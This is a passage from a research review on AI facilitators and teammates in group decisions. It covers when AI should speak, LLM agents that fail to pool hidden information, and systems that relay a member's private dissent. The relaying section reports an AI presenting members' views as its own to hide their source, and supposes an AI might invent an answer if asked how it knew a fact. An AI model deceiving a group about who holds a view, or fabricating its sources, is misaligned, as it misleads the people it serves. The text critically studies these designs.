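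Groups whose AI stayed out of the discussion made the most accurate decisions and felt most in control of them. An AI that only asked questions brought out significantly more private information, but the decisions were worse and members were less satisfied. Hsu attributes this to overload, because members had more facts but no help fitting them together. An AI that only integrated information made the experience better but didn't bring out enough new facts to improve the decision.

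The two functions worked better together than their separate effects would predict, but the groups with no intervention were still the most accurate. The combination seems to have offset some of the harm from asking questions. Hsu lists among the study's limitations the timing of the interventions and the influence of members who started with the correct preference. Both also complicate the comparison between the larger experiments.

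Hsu's results help explain why summaries might matter, but summaries may not be enough. In the three-city experiment, GPT-4o asked for facts and kept a tally, and groups still chose the wrong city most of the time. How the summary presents the facts may matter, because members can see from a tally which option has more points in its favour but may still discount the points they find surprising. A facilitator could ask the group to compare the options on one question at a time, such as how each candidate has handled a failing project, before anyone returns to an overall preference. None of these experiments tested that approach separately.

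### Choosing the moment

A summary that comes too early may strengthen the wrong favourite, because shared facts tend to come up first. In the professor task, if members had mentioned only the ratings that everyone could see, an accurate summary would put C ahead, with two exceptional ratings to one each for A and B. A summary that comes after the vote is too late to affect the decision.

Choosing the right moment to contribute to a live conversation is still hard for AI models. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to take part in 35 group chats about research or about planning trips and events. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their discussions. Members of each group then marked the best point for each message and the range of acceptable points, or said that it should not appear.

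The researchers gave 15 AI models the same messages and tested when they would post them. In the live version, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided whether to post the message or wait. In the hindsight version, it read the whole conversation before choosing when to post.

| Who chose the moment | Matched a participant's ideal point | Too early for every participant |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
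| People who had not been in the chat, live | 23.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with hindsight | 57.8% | not comparable |

The model figures are averages across models and settings. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best live result, 32.8%, which was better than the human average. The ideal timing is also partly a matter of taste, since participants all agreed on it for only 30% of the messages. But the models' errors were very one-sided, with only 1% of their live choices coming too late for everyone.

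The models' recorded reasoning suggests this was because they almost never considered whether a later moment would be better. In 93% of cases where they explained a decision to speak, they argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn. Letting them see five turns ahead raised the share of ideal choices only to 22.4%.

Córdova and colleagues' system could make the same mistake, because it asked GPT-5 how helpful a message would be "right now". The threshold and the check for new messages made the system less likely to speak, but neither required it to compare speaking now with waiting. However, Wang and colleagues tested factual contributions, and the best time for a summary or a challenge may be easier to recognise.

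Another approach, described in *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is for the system to stay silent unless it detects one of eight kinds of breakdown, including going round in circles, forgetting an earlier constraint, leaving out an important perspective and committing to something before resolving its risks. The system then chooses a response designed for that problem, such as reminding the group of what it has overlooked.

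In a test with 3,244 points from real and synthetic conversations, ProACT did better than an AI that simply wrote the next message. Half of those points called for silence, which put the simpler AI at a disadvantage. Another LLM judged whether the responses were appropriate, and no groups used the system to make decisions. The test shows that an AI can follow a more selective policy, but not that the policy helps people make better decisions.

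If someone on the hiring committee mentions the rescued project and the discussion moves on without a response, the facilitator could ask how the project affects the comparison between the candidates. It would have to ask before the vote, and preferably after the committee had heard what else its members knew.

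## When the AI itself holds facts or joins as a team member

If an AI already had the information about the rescued project, it could tell the committee directly instead of trying to draw it out of the third member. This would be a content intervention, with the AI acting more like a colleague than a chair. Experiments suggest that this can work well, but mainly when the AI has all the information the members hold between them.

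### An AI with all the facts, or only some of them

Zercher and colleagues gave 215 German-speaking students in 81 teams the pilot-hiring task from the earlier experiment on disagreement. The students had ten minutes to memorise a sheet with some of the 40 facts, then up to half an hour to talk face to face. They knew that each held some private facts and that one candidate was best.

There were three kinds of team:

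- **No AI:** 25 teams of three people.
- **A fully informed AI:** 28 teams of three people and Alex, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had all 40 facts.
- **A partly informed AI:** 28 teams of two people and Alex, which had only the sheet that a third person would have received.

The teams typed questions to Alex on a laptop. Alex did not run the discussion, and the researchers didn't tell anyone how much information it had. They instructed it to weigh every good and bad point equally, so it recommended the best candidate when it had all the facts and a weaker one when it had only one sheet.

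| | No AI | Partly informed AI | Fully informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 7 of 25 (28%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 86% | 82% |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 58% | 79% |
| Best candidate's estimated lead on those facts | 1.2 points | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Teams that followed Alex's recommendation | – | 41% | 79% |

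The estimated lead is a rough calculation from the researchers' figures. The best candidate's three bad points were shared, along with one good point, and the other six good points were private. Each rival had four good points, all shared, and six bad points, all private. Suppose a team mentions a fraction s of the shared facts and a fraction u of the private ones, spread evenly over the candidates. The best candidate then scores 6u − 2s and each rival scores 4s − 6u, so the lead is

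12u − 6s

The partly informed AI brought more private facts into the discussion, but also more shared facts, and the lead grew only a little. With the fully informed AI, the lead nearly quadrupled.

The fully informed AI also weakened the influence of first preferences. At least one person had preferred the best candidate from the start in six of the seven successful teams without an AI, and in all eight successful teams with the partly informed AI. With the fully informed AI, success did not clearly depend on having such a supporter at the start. GPT-4o did not weaken the influence of first preferences in the three-city experiment, where it could only ask people for facts and organise what they said.

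Teams had to ask Alex for its information, and not all of them did. Of the 22 teams that got the complete list from the fully informed AI, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. The teams that asked may have been more thorough in general, so the list may not fully explain their better results.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the list from that of the recommendation, because Alex supplied both. Some teams may have taken its advice without weighing the candidates again. Nine of the 28 teams still chose wrongly, whereas in the original pilot experiment every group that had all the facts from the start chose correctly. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but we would expect such a gap if people judge a complete list less fairly once they have a favourite.

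### Why the partly informed AI didn't help

Zercher and colleagues begin their explanation with social validation, one of the causes of failure in the information asymmetries model. When Alex had all the facts, every private fact it listed was also on somebody's sheet, so that person could confirm it. When Alex had only its own sheet, it held eight facts that nobody else in the team had seen. On the videotapes, people reacted to these facts with more surprise than to a colleague's private facts. These teams discussed them at length, asked Alex to repeat its information and questioned its answers more often than the other teams did. They also trusted Alex less, with an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 compared with 3.5.

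Some of this doubt was justified, because the partly informed Alex recommended the wrong candidate. About four in ten teams followed its advice and so were bound to fail. To succeed, teams had to reject the recommendation but still use the facts behind it, and few did both. An AI that has only some of the facts might do better to share them without making a recommendation, although none of the teams had an AI that did this.

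Another likely reason is that Alex contributed its own facts without drawing out anyone else's. There were 24 private facts, eight on each sheet, and teams with the partly informed AI mentioned about 14 of them. If these included all eight of Alex's, the two people mentioned only about six of their 16, or 36%, which is no better than the 39% in teams without an AI. The teams with the partly informed AI also had one fewer person, which may have affected the discussion in other ways.

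An AI on the hiring committee that had read only the references would be in the same position. It would recommend the second candidate, as the members already do, and the group still wouldn't hear about the rescued project. To be useful, the AI would have to recognise that its information was incomplete and ask the other members what they know.

### Whether language models share the human bias

Models newer than GPT-3.5 have also had trouble recognising that others may have information they lack. Researchers have studied this by replacing the people in hidden-profile tasks with LLM agents, separate copies of a model that send one another messages.

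Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, began with nine tasks, six of them adapted from studies of people. In one of the new tasks, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town and that a mudslide has blocked the driveway up North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

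- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the walking trails up North Hill. Counting good and bad points wouldn't solve this task, because the facts matter only in combination.

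Nobody told the agents that their information differed. In the three evacuation tasks, agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 1% of the time before discussion and 20% after 15 rounds of messages, but a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 43% of the time without discussion. Li and colleagues also ran the evacuation tasks with 24 groups of four people and found that the agents' performance was broadly comparable to the human groups'.

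The latest version of this test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. *BASIS* (2026), which reuses them, lists 58 for groups of four agents and seven for groups of three. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports this version's results for 15 models. Groups with divided information averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. The models could usually work out the answer when they had all the facts, but groups often failed to pool them. The paper attributes this to agents not recognising that information might be unevenly spread, or not acting on that possibility.

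The results resemble those of human groups, but the causes can't all be the same. An agent can see its facts throughout the discussion, so it is less likely to misremember them than a student who has handed back a sheet. It also isn't competing for promotion, so it lacks that motive to withhold facts. Knowing that information is divided does not seem to be enough for people, since Zercher and colleagues told every team that members held private facts, and those without an AI still succeeded only 28% of the time.

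In the nine-task version, Li and colleagues varied how cooperative or contradictory they told the agents to be. Cooperative agents tended to seek agreement before they had sought information. More contradictory agents brought out a wider range of views and were individually more accurate, but their groups found it harder to agree on an answer. *Consilience* (2026) argues that adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning, and that a system has to decide when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop. A facilitator makes much the same decisions for a group of people.

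Agents may exchange information without combining it. In *Silo-Bench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave groups of agents 30 algorithmic tasks in which each agent saw only a fragment of the problem. Over 1,620 runs, the agents organised themselves sensibly and communicated actively, but systematically failed to combine what they shared. Dennis's human groups had a similar problem when they used meeting software.

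The HiddenBench results predate the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better. Giving each committee member a personal assistant and letting the assistants confer would recreate the hidden profile among the assistants. If the weakness persists, this evidence suggests that a committee would be safer giving all its information to one AI.

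### What an AI teammate does to the people

An AI team member takes up some of the conversation, and this may be more than its contributions justify. In a July 2026 study, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, playing a fixed character called Clever Lamarr.

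*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes student teams in which an AI member talked more than anyone else and added the least new information. Its messages mostly followed on from its own earlier ones. Students on these teams responded less to one another than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status in the group. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. The effect appeared almost immediately.

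This could be serious for a group with a hidden profile. The third member of the hiring committee is more likely to mention the rescued project if a colleague responds to what she has already said about the first candidate. If her colleagues are busy answering the AI, they may not respond to her. But Nixon and colleagues had no strong measure of decision quality, so the study can't show whether the teams also made worse decisions.

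Graffius notes that the design allows other explanations. The AI teams had two people and the others had three, and that difference alone changes how people interact. The researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it may have talked more because students who felt less valued went quiet. The AI was also a small model with one personality. Its replies were limited to 50 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs produce), or roughly 40 words, so short messages are evidently not enough to stop an AI from dominating.

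Other studies agree in part. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found that teams of two people and an AI took turns about as evenly as teams of three people, but the number of words varied more between members. People also built on the AI's ideas less often than on one another's. They may have ignored these ideas or accepted them without further discussion, which would be riskier if the AI was wrong. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) found in two randomised experiments that exposure to an AI changed the language people shared, what they paid attention to as a group and how close they felt. An AI could therefore affect which facts a group considers without arguing for an option.

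The effects aren't all bad, and they may not last. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), people's posts were more varied when AI agents took part, with an average similarity of about 0.3 compared with 0.4 without AI. It was also much less common to go without a reply. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams for five weeks. At first, teams whose AI had a supportive role rated their collaboration lower than teams whose AI focused on the thinking, but later they rated it higher. A change like that would not show up in an 18-minute session between strangers.

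*Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles In Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of an AI teammate with an AI facilitator. Six groups of four colleagues solved digital escape-room puzzles with clues spread over two screens. Each group worked once without an AI, once with a facilitator that summarised the discussion and suggested ways to divide the work, and once with a "peer" that offered its own ideas but didn't know the solution.

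Participants thought the facilitator made little difference, and several found its summaries late or redundant. The peer was sometimes much more useful. One person said its hints led to most of their group's solutions. But it also interrupted people with suggestions about the wrong part of the puzzle, and some talked less to their teammates because they were typing to the AI. One described it as a "fifth person that you interact with kind of alone". These impressions come from interviews with 24 people at one company, but they suggest the same trade-off as the larger studies. An AI with something to contribute can help more than one that only manages the discussion, but it can also draw members' attention away from each other.

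### Viewpoints that nobody in the group holds

An AI can also contribute a perspective that is missing from the group. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built a system to do this for discussions of Dutch climate policy. They took a national survey of more than 12,000 people, grouped respondents with similar backgrounds and opinions, and had an LLM turn each group into a profile of an imaginary person with attitudes, motives and typical arguments.

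During a discussion, the AI identified which of these people was most clearly missing. It then looked for objections that this person might have but nobody had raised, and searched a set of documents for supporting evidence. Every three minutes, it showed the group a card describing the missing person and presented the objections. Xia and colleagues called this "deliberative AI" and compared it with a "supportive AI" that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

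Sixteen students in four groups tried both versions, discussing compulsory home insulation and other energy improvements in one session and offshore wind farms in the other. With the deliberative AI, most groups' average views became more moderate. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Students also said the deliberative AI did more to bring in new arguments and make them reconsider.

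The study had four groups and did not test the changes in opinion for significance, so its results are only an early indication. The result for the supportive AI is still a useful warning, because many AI facilitators summarise and look for agreement, and in a hidden profile the option members already agree on is usually wrong.

Climate policy has no correct answer that an experimenter could score, and more moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate. A simulated person can supply an argument, which the group can judge on its merits whatever its source. The rescued project, however, is a claim about an event, and it counts in the first candidate's favour only because the event happened and someone saw it. An AI couldn't find it in a survey or infer it from the references. If an AI made up such an episode, the committee would have a false reason to appoint her and no witness to question.

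The same limit applies to an AI with broad general knowledge. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI did as well at developing new product ideas as two-person teams without it. Much of what a colleague contributes to such a task is expertise that a model could have learned in training, but it can't have learned there what one committee member saw at a former workplace.

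A simulated viewpoint could still help bring out the real fact. For example, the AI might simulate a person whose former manager couldn't cope with a crisis, and who wants to know how each candidate has handled one. That question might remind the third member of the project, though she would still have to tell the group about it.

### Handing the facts over to the AI

Giving all the facts to one AI avoids much of the problem. Discussion of shared facts no longer crowds out private ones, and the AI can list every fact before anyone votes. This approach looks promising, given the 68% success rate with the fully informed Alex and the 80.7% rate for single agents in HiddenBench.

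In both cases, however, the experimenters gave the AI its facts. A real committee's AI would depend on the members to write down what they knew, and some of the same obstacles would return. The third member would have to think of the rescued project, consider it worth including and be willing to include it. A private form sent before the meeting could help with the first two by asking what each member knows about the candidates from their own experience. It would do little about a member who gains by keeping quiet, and a member who had learned something in confidence would have to decide whether to give it to the AI.

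An AI working from members' recollections would also repeat their mistakes, whereas Alex's facts were all true. It could list a false fact among true ones, making it look just as reliable, and the groups Lightle and colleagues studied rarely caught errors in private facts. Alex also had a rule for weighing the facts, which a hiring committee would not have.

Members would then need a way to know when to trust the result. Zercher and colleagues' teams couldn't see whether Alex had all the facts or only a single sheet. They followed the good recommendation about twice as often as the bad one, but the bad one still misled 41% of teams. An AI could help by showing which facts it had used, which members had supplied information and which had not. The person who supplied a fact could then confirm it in front of the others, as members did when the fully informed Alex listed something from their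 own sheets.

If the third member leaves the rescued project off her form, the AI will probably recommend the second candidate and give an orderly list of reasons. She would then have to contradict the AI as well as her colleagues.

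## Passing on what a member will not say openly

The third member of the hiring committee may remember the rescued project and still keep quiet. The head of department has already said that he prefers the second candidate, and she will need his support for her next promotion. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people hold back in discussions. Often they have something to say but fear that colleagues will think them uninformed, disruptive or difficult to work with. Some even publicly agree with a majority they privately think is wrong, which psychologists call compliance.

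A nudge can make things worse for someone in this position. If the AI names her in front of the committee, she has to contradict the head of department, pretend she has nothing to add, or visibly decline to answer. If the AI nudges her privately, the others don't see it, but she still has to make the point herself.

Relaying means a member tells the AI something privately and the AI shares it with the group in its own words. In the version researchers have tested most directly, the AI also presents the point as its own view, so the others don't learn that a colleague disagrees with them.

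### How relaying works

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, describe a relaying system for text chats. It works in four steps:

1. A member sends the AI a direct message that nobody else can see, and the system stores it.
2. After about eight messages from people in the group chat, the AI takes a turn. If a private message is waiting, an LLM paraphrases it.
3. The AI posts the paraphrase as its own opinion.
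4. If no private message is waiting, the AI writes a counterargument. It summarises the view that most members seem to favour, expresses some sympathy with it and then gently questions it.

The AI-written counterarguments serve partly to disguise members' private messages. If the AI spoke only when it had a private message to pass on, every post would reveal that someone in the group disagreed. When it also raises its own objections, the others can't tell which ones came from a colleague. Paraphrasing the message also hides the member's writing style.

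The designers hoped people would feel safer disagreeing if the AI passed on what they would not say openly. This works by misleading the rest of the group about whose view they are hearing, which is an ethical problem even if the member benefits.

### What happened when juniors used it

Members who used relaying ended up feeling less safe. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 96 people in South Korea, split into 24 groups of four. They randomly made three members of each group seniors and one a junior. They told everyone that the seniors would evaluate the junior afterwards and decide whether to award a bonus, but in the end they paid everyone the same.

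The groups discussed which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. Each task had a safe option, a bold option and a less attractive compromise. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with an ambitious choice, so each group's junior usually disagreed with everyone else.

Every group did one task without AI and the other with an AI based on GPT-4o. In 12 groups, the AI only wrote counterarguments, while in the other 12 it also relayed the junior's private messages. Only the junior knew about the private channel. The chat labelled each message as coming from a senior, the junior or the AI.

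| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI-written counterarguments | Relaying and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they had influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Were satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

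*The first four rows use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).*

The first row shows psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without suffering for it. Relaying significantly lowered juniors' psychological safety and significantly raised their sense of marginalisation, while seniors' ratings hardly changed. AI-written counterarguments alone had no clear effect on juniors' psychological safety, but they felt less marginalised and were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome.

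The figures in the table probably understate the harm from relaying, because the average of 4.25 without AI covers all 24 juniors, including the 12 who never used relaying. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the 12 counterargument groups separately, since the averages with the AI are identical. The juniors in those groups averaged 3.67 without the AI, so the other 12 must have averaged about 4.83. Their sense of safety therefore fell by about 1.7 points with relaying, rather than 1.1.

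The evidence is weak for Lee, Hwang and colleagues' claim that relaying increases participation. Juniors typed more characters but sent no more messages, and the difference in characters was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the same groups also typed more, although they didn't know about the private channel, so these groups may have been more talkative anyway.

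Neither kind of AI seems to have changed what the groups decided. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that the final choice matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases across all conditions. The AI-written counterarguments made juniors happier with the outcome, but this doesn't mean the seniors gave more weight to the juniors' views.

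### Why relaying made juniors feel worse

Interviews suggest that the seniors discounted what the AI said and that juniors saw their own points discounted as a result. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Another said that its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. A junior who had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

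The seniors could ignore an AI-written counterargument without hurting anyone. When they ignored a message the AI had relayed for a junior, they unknowingly dismissed a colleague, who couldn't object without revealing that the message was theirs. One junior also said the AI's independent dissent made them feel less like the only person who stood out.

Disguising juniors' points as the AI's own may also have made them easier to dismiss. The AI argued against whatever most people favoured, and seniors noticed that its position changed when the group's did. Some came to see it as merely contrarian. Juniors' sincere objections were presented to them in the same way as those the AI generated automatically.

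Using the private channel was also hard work. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn. One complained that the AI's paraphrase sounded too formal. Lee and colleagues suggest letting people edit and approve the wording and choose when the AI posts it. This could make the message more accurate and better timed, but seniors who ignore it because it comes from an AI would still have that reason.

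Lee and Lee argue that designers have confused anonymity with authenticity. Anonymity hides who is speaking, while authenticity means that the contribution still feels like the member's own and the group treats it as a real person's view. Relaying gave juniors anonymity but took away much of their ownership of what they said, and they couldn't earn credit for a good point or answer questions about it.

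### How far the result applies

Only 12 juniors used relaying, and a single question measured their sense of safety. Participants acted out assigned ranks in a session of less than two hours, with a bonus of a few dollars at stake. Someone who could lose a job might value the protection more, and Lee and colleagues think relaying may still be useful where open disagreement brings severe punishment. They didn't test relaying alone, so they can't separate its effects from those of the AI-written counterarguments used with it.

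The juniors were also passing on opinions rather than facts that anyone could check. Seniors who preferred the safe option could reasonably remain unconvinced by an argument for the bold one. They might have responded differently to a specific claim about a candidate, especially one they could verify.

Older research with hidden profiles gives some reason for doubt, though. McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997), in *The Eyes Have It*, asked groups to choose an investment, either face to face or through computers with or without names. People in the minority argued their case most often when they were anonymous, but influenced the decision most when they met face to face. Some of that difference may come from typing rather than anonymity. Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, combined 12 investigations of computer-supported groups to examine the effects of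 anonymity. The only reliable effect of anonymity was more contributions, especially critical ones. They found no evidence that it improved decisions.

### Saying that a member is behind the message

One alternative is to tell the group that the AI speaks for its members, without saying who is behind each point. Shen and colleagues tried this with SecondVoice, a system for people in the same room who wear mixed-reality headsets, which add computer images to their view. Everyone sees a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. A member privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest something, picks a topic and selects one of several points written by an LLM. Bob waits for a pause, raises his hand and makes the point aloud as if it were his own, but participants knew beforehand that his points came from members.

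Sixteen students in four groups did two tasks, one of them a hidden profile about choosing a university president. Each group used Bob for one task and an anonymous text board for the other. Eight people said they had used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, and three said the same of the board. This difference could be due to chance. Bob spoke 13 times in the recorded sessions, and three of those times led to an exchange among several people. None of the six posts on the board did. In one hidden-profile discussion, Bob asked about a candidate's community work, and the group began to consider whether that candidate was the strongest.

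The questionnaires showed no reliable difference between Bob and the board, including in how safe people felt. Participants knew that Bob spoke for a member, but they didn't always respect what he said. One participant watched the group gradually stop treating Bob as a person and felt uncomfortable when it dismissed her opinion. Another worried that someone else might take the credit for a good idea. Sometimes Bob raised his hand after the group had decided.

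Shen and colleagues also point out that anonymous messages weaken accountability. A member can make a controversial claim without having to defend it, and one person who uses Bob repeatedly can sound like several people who agree. Limiting how often each person can use the system would reduce this problem, but might also stop someone who has several useful facts from sharing them all.

The menu of points is a poor fit for hidden profiles, because the LLM bases it on what the group has discussed. The LLM might offer the third member a general challenge to the second candidate, but it couldn't offer a point about the rescued project if nobody had mentioned it, so she would need to enter that fact herself.

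She would also have to decide how much the AI could change her words. In *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*, Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha (2024) asked people about an AI that would collect members' opinions and post them together. Participants wanted it to leave out names, especially when the person they disagreed with was a boss, a school principal or an older relative. Some wanted it to rephrase their opinions so that nobody could recognise their writing, while others wanted it to keep their exact words because they feared it would misrepresent them.

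A private channel may also lead the majority to ask more questions. In *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016) gave 50 teams a hidden profile in which one member had all the private facts needed to choose the best of three companies. In some teams, everyone knew that members could send one another private messages. The informed member shared no more facts in these teams, but the majority asked roughly twice as many questions about the best company and who knew what. These teams' decisions scored 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.7 for the other teams, and nearly all of the gain was in teams using email rather than live chat.

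Swaab and colleagues attribute this to the majority feeling less in control of the discussion. In another of their experiments, people paid more attention to a dissenting colleague only if they expected others to use the private channel. The seniors in the relaying experiment didn't know a channel existed, so it couldn't have affected them this way. Announcing the channel might make seniors listen more carefully, but Swaab and colleagues tested private messages between people, not messages to an AI.

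### Why anonymity fails for a fact only one person could know

Leaving out a name protects someone only if the message could have come from several people. This is difficult in a small group. If the AI tells a committee of three that one member has a concern, each of the other two has only two people to suspect. One participant in the SecondVoice study guessed the source of a message by noticing who wasn't speaking.

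A private fact makes the problem much worse, because only one member could have supplied it. If the AI mentions the rescued project, the head of department only has to remember which colleague once worked with the first candidate. Paraphrasing can't remove this clue without also removing the fact. The AI-written counterarguments don't help either, because an AI could argue for the bold option using the files everyone had read, but it couldn't have learned about the project from them. If someone asked how it knew, it would have to reveal that it had a source, refuse to answer or make something up.

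The AI could make the message less specific, but then the committee would have less to work with.

| What the AI tells the committee | What the committee can do with it | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| The first candidate rescued a failing project at her old job | Weigh it against the references | The member who worked with her |
| A member thinks the first candidate would be good in a crisis | Very little without the reason | Someone on the committee |
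| It may be worth asking both candidates' referees about failing projects | Find out independently | Nobody in particular |

The detail that identifies the third member is also the main reason to believe her. Anonymity works better when several members know a fact but none wants to raise it, such as a candidate's reputation for bullying. The others then can't tell who reported it, and more than one person can confirm it.

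Her colleagues might not know that she once worked with the candidate, which would give her some protection at first, but they could find out from her CV or the candidate. An AI that offers to relay a fact should therefore warn the member when the fact itself could identify her.

### Helping the member speak, or asking everyone

If the third member is willing to take some risk, the AI could help her raise the point herself. It could suggest neutral wording, such as describing what she saw without criticising the head of department's choice, and help her prepare for questions. She would keep her authorship and credibility, and could correct any misunderstanding. One junior in the relaying experiment said they would keep using the AI for support, but not as a substitute for voicing their own opinions.

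An AI could also raise a point first and let the member develop it. One SecondVoice user had Bob introduce a point, saw the group take it up and then joined the discussion to develop it. The AI-written counterarguments might help in a similar way by showing that disagreement is acceptable before a junior has to speak. But the third member would still have to reveal what she knows in front of the person she fears, and better wording won't protect her if he is likely to retaliate. Preparing before the meeting would at least avoid the strain that juniors felt when they tried to manage the AI and the discussion at the same time.

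The AI could instead ask everyone on the committee, before the vote, to write down what they know about how each candidate has handled a failing project. This would not single anyone out. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short reply from each member so that the group can't ignore the AI's question. But the third member might leave the project out again, this time in writing, which would make it harder for her to mention later.

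By asking the referees, the committee could learn about the project from someone with less to fear and get independent confirmation, which it can't get from the AI relaying what the third member said. However, this would delay the decision, and a referee might not know about the project or might choose not to discuss it. If the AI suggested the question only because of what the third member had told it, it would be using her information, so it should ask for her consent first. Even a general question could make the head of department suspicious if it came just after he had seen her typing to the AI.

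## How an AI serving every member should weigh private knowledge

Suppose the third member of the hiring committee tells the AI about the rescued project in private. The AI has to decide how to balance her interests against her colleagues', how strongly her story supports the first candidate, and whether it may tell anyone else. These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The AI may have to follow the head of department's instructions even when a junior member has the best evidence, and it may have to keep that evidence confidential even if it would settle the decision.

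### Whose interests count

A principal is a person on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions and interests it must take into account. A committee's facilitator has several principals, and they may want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the AI's task as choosing the action a that gives the highest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

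among the actions that the permission rules allow. Uᵢ(a) is the utility of the action to member i, which covers getting their task done, protecting their privacy and satisfying their preferences. The weight wᵢ is the priority that member gets. The permission rules are absolute, so the AI may not reveal one member's information to someone who isn't entitled to it, however much the others would benefit.

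The weights apply only to members' interests. If all three committee members want the better candidate, they have the same utility U, and the weighted sum is U(a) times the total weight. The same action is then best whatever the weights are. Doubling the third member's weight would make no difference, because the committee's problem is that it doesn't know which candidate is better.

To include that uncertainty, the AI can replace each member's utility with an average over the possibilities:

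P(first is better) × Uᵢ(a if first is better) + P(second is better) × Uᵢ(a if second is better)

Evidence changes the probabilities P, and the AI uses the same probabilities for every member. Someone outside the committee who used to work with the first candidate has no weight in the sum, but what he saw could change the probabilities more than anything the members know.

The weights matter when members want different things. For example, the head of department might prefer the second candidate partly because she would be his ally. The formula can't show how much that motive should count. In Yang and colleagues' version, someone outside the system sets the weights.

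AI developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow, but a ranking by role is not enough for a committee. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction from OpenAI, developers or users has a level of authority that determines which should apply in a conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists similar principals for Claude: Anthropic, operators who build products on it, and end users. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should also give weight to.

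The three committee members would all be users, so these levels don't separate them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, reports that when instructions are at the same level, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. Preferring later instructions makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but in a committee it would favour whoever spoke last. The company deploying the facilitator would do better to set its own rule, such as letting the chair control the agenda while any member can ask for a fact to be considered. The facilitator still couldn't use any ranking of instructions to judge whose evidence is sound.

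### Why a vote can count the same evidence several times

In a simple example, five people are choosing between options A and B, with no reason at first to prefer either. They all know a clue that is three times as likely to turn up if B is better as if A is better. One of them also has a private clue that is eight times as likely to turn up if A is better as if B is better. The two clues are connected only because both depend on which option is better.

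The four people who know only the shared clue each give B a 75% chance of being better. The fifth person multiplies the odds from both clues, 8 × 1/3, and gets 8 to 3 in favour of A, or a 73% chance that A is better. An AI could combine their views in several ways.

| How the AI combines the five views | Result |
|---|---|
| Takes a vote | B wins, 4 to 1 |
| Averages the five probabilities | B, 65% |
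| Treats the five opinions as independent evidence | B, 97% |
| Counts each clue once | A, 73% |

The 97% comes from multiplying the odds behind all five opinions. Four people have odds of 3 to 1 for B and the fifth has 3 to 8, so the product is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3/8, or about 30 to 1. This counts the shared clue five times and the private clue once. Multiplying would be correct if each of the five had found a separate clue for B of the same strength, but they all saw the same one, so agreement among four of them adds no evidence.

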